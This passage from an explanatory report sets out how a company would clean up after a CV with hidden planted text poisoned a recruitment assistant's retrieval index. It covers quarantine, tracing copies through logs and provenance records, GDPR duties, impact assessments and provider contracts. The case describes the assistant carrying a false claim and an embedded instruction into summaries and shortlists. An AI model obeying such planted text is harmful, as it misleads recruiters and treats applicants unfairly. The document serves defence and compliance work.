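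Labels also help keep purposes separate. The German authorities recommend giving staff a different role for each purpose and checking that they have the right one before they search. They also ask organisations to check whether creating embeddings still serves the purpose the data was collected for. An applicant who sent a CV for one payroll job has not necessarily agreed to appear in searches for every future vacancy. A talent pool would be a separate purpose, with its own legal basis and its own part of the index.

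Keeping each employer's documents apart, which the authorities call tenant separation, also makes clean-up easier for a software supplier. If the supplier finds a poisoned CV in one employer's index, it doesn't have to search the others for copies.

Finally, the company needs a way to quarantine a document, which means excluding it from searches without deleting it. Deleting a suspicious CV at once would destroy the evidence, and leaving it in the index would let it affect more answers.

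### Cleaning up after the doctored CV

The German authorities and the EDPS explain how deletion and correction rights apply, but neither sets out a procedure for cleaning up after poisoning. Suppose the company discovers the hidden text 45 days after it indexed the CV. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Quarantine the CV.** Staff also block its identifier, or the next synchronisation with the applicant database may index the file again.
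2. **Find the passages.** The identifier leads to the CV's own passages. A search for the same wording finds copies that have lost their labels, and other CVs made from the same template.
3. **Find the answers.** The search log lists every question that returned one of the passages. If the log is incomplete, the traceback algorithms described earlier can start from a known wrong answer.
4. **Follow the copies.** Provenance records lead from those answers to saved summaries, shortlists and memories. Staff quarantine each one and look for anything the assistant made from it, until they find nothing new.
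5. **Clear caches and conversation histories.** A cache stores ready-made results for repeated questions, so it can return the false claim after the CV has gone. An old conversation can put the claim back into the context window.
6. **Deal with backups.** It is often impractical to edit one file in an old backup. Staff can instead keep a list of removed identifiers and apply it whenever they restore one.
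7. **Test the result.** Staff repeat the affected questions and check that neither the claim nor the instruction comes back.

If the log shows that the system retrieved the passages for 30 questions, six answers became saved summaries, and two of those summaries were used in a shortlist and an interview plan, the company has 39 items to check, including the CV. Someone has to read all 30 answers, though many will probably be harmless because a model doesn't use every passage it receives.

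Removing text doesn't undo decisions based on it. If the payroll claim helped its author get an interview, the recruiter should compare the applicants again, including those left off the shortlist, using the original documents. Article 19 of the GDPR requires the company to tell outside recipients, such as a recruitment agency, about data it has corrected or erased, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Colleagues who received the summary need to know too. The rules on data breaches determine whether the company must also notify the authority or the other applicants.

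The company should ask the applicant for an explanation before accusing her of anything, because the hidden text may have come from a template. She keeps her rights whether or not she added the text herself. If she asks for her data, the company should include the hidden text and any summaries about her, and remove other applicants' details where necessary.

If she asks for erasure, the company can delete the working copies but keep what it needs for a legal claim, under an exception in Article 17. The exception doesn't cover a file kept only because it might be useful one day. The evidence could include the original file, the extracted text, the relevant log entries and a record of what staff changed. It should be kept in a separate store that the assistant can't search and only a few people can access, with a date set for review.

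Other applicants may also need corrections. The EDPS gives the example of someone who complains that a staff chatbot produces false information about their employment history. The institution finds no source for the error and says it can't correct it. It can investigate only after the person sends the whole conversation, and it then instructs the model not to repeat the claim. If the error had come from a stored document, a provenance record would have helped, and removing the document would have been a better remedy than an instruction, which leaves the false text in place and relies on the model to ignore it.

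### Logs, broad indexes and scanning

The logs that an investigation needs also hold personal data, which is a reason to delete them early. In one EDPS example, an institution keeps chatbot conversations for 30 days and then has nothing left to give a person who asks for them. With the same limit, the recruitment company would have no record of the first 15 of the 45 days that the CV was in the index.

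As a compromise, the company could keep the full text of questions and answers for 30 days and a reduced log for a year. The reduced log would record only the time, the user and the identifiers of the retrieved passages and saved files. It could show that an early question had returned the CV and that the answer was saved as a summary, but not what the answer contained. It would still be personal data, because it links a recruiter to an applicant, but a thief would learn much less from it. Bodea and colleagues warn that systems can retrieve stored answers in response to later questions, so the company should keep both logs out of the assistant's index.

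Deciding how much to index involves a similar choice. If a recruiter's mailbox holds 20,000 messages and 1,500 concern hiring, indexing all of them lets the assistant find a reference that nobody filed, but it also exposes 18,500 unrelated messages. If the assistant is only for hiring, the narrower index is easier to justify, and the recruiter can still search the whole mailbox without the assistant.

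Software that scans for hidden text examines more of each document than a recruiter would, including metadata, invisible layers and images of every page. It may find things an applicant never meant to send, such as comments from an earlier draft. The company can reduce the intrusion by running the scan on its own machines, deleting the page images afterwards and showing a reviewer only the passages that don't match those images. It should also tell applicants about the scan, which might deter some of them from hiding text.

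### Impact assessments and contracts

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The EDPS presumes a high risk when the AI Act classes a system, such as recruitment software, as high-risk because of its effect on fundamental rights. The Act's own duties have been postponed, but this GDPR requirement still applies.

The assessment should list every source and who can write to it, every place where copies may end up, and every way data can leave, because a general description of "an AI assistant for recruiters" would miss most of the risks in this case. It should also contain the results of tests with planted text, the reasons for the chosen log retention periods, and the risks that remain. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the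 Spanish guide similarly requires the controller to design and document the data flows. According to the BayLfD's note, a retrieval system contains more than one AI model, and the embedding model also processes personal data.

The company has to update the assessment when the system changes. If the provider adds long-term memory or the ability to create files, an assessment of the old version no longer covers everywhere a planted instruction can go. The EDPS tells institutions to consult it if they find risks they can't reduce by reasonable means.

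Many of the clean-up steps are impossible without the provider's help, so the contract has to cover them. Article 28 of the GDPR already requires processors to help with people's requests, delete or return data when the service ends, and allow audits. For a retrieval system, the company should also ask for:

- search logs that identify the retrieved passages, in a form it can export
- a way to quarantine a document immediately
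- deadlines for deleting passages, embeddings, caches and backups
- separation from other customers that doesn't depend on instructions to the model
- advance notice of new features and changes to the parser or embedding model
- a ban on training with its data, unless it agrees
- permission to test the system with planted text

The EDPS points to standard clauses for controllers and processors, and to model clauses for buying AI that the European Commission helped develop. A small employer may have little power to change a large provider's terms, but it can still choose a product that offers these functions or leave its most sensitive documents out of the index.

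### Recommended measures and tested ones

Bodea and colleagues also gave privacy measures for retrieval systems two scores from 0 to 1. The first reflects how much attention researchers gave a measure. The second reflects how many of the papers on it published code, used more than one dataset and discussed running costs. Both scores are relative, so a zero means the lowest result in the review, not that no work exists.

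| Measure | Attention | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymising stored data | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Access control for the index | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Filtering text to stop poisoning | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Guardrails against prompt injection | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The access control score is low because few researchers have tested permissions thoroughly in retrieval systems. It isn't evidence that permissions fail, since companies have used them in ordinary databases for decades. The team last searched in July 2025, so the scores leave out many of the newer defences against prompt injection.

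The review found no experiments that combined protections at several stages and few tests on live systems. This is a serious gap because each step in the life cycle above depends on earlier ones. FIDES showed in a benchmark that labels can stop planted instructions, but only if the labels are right. Traceback has worked in laboratory tests. The case for retention periods, quarantine, impact assessments and contract terms rests on law and ordinary good practice, without measurements of how much they reduce harm from poisoning.

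A company can partly test how well its records trace copies of a document. It can put a harmless document with a unique phrase into the index, let staff use the assistant normally for two weeks, and then ask the clean-up team to find every copy from the logs and provenance records. It can then search all its systems for the phrase and compare the results, although this search will miss copies that the assistant has reworded. If the search finds 20 copies and the team found only 18 of them, the other two show where the records are incomplete.
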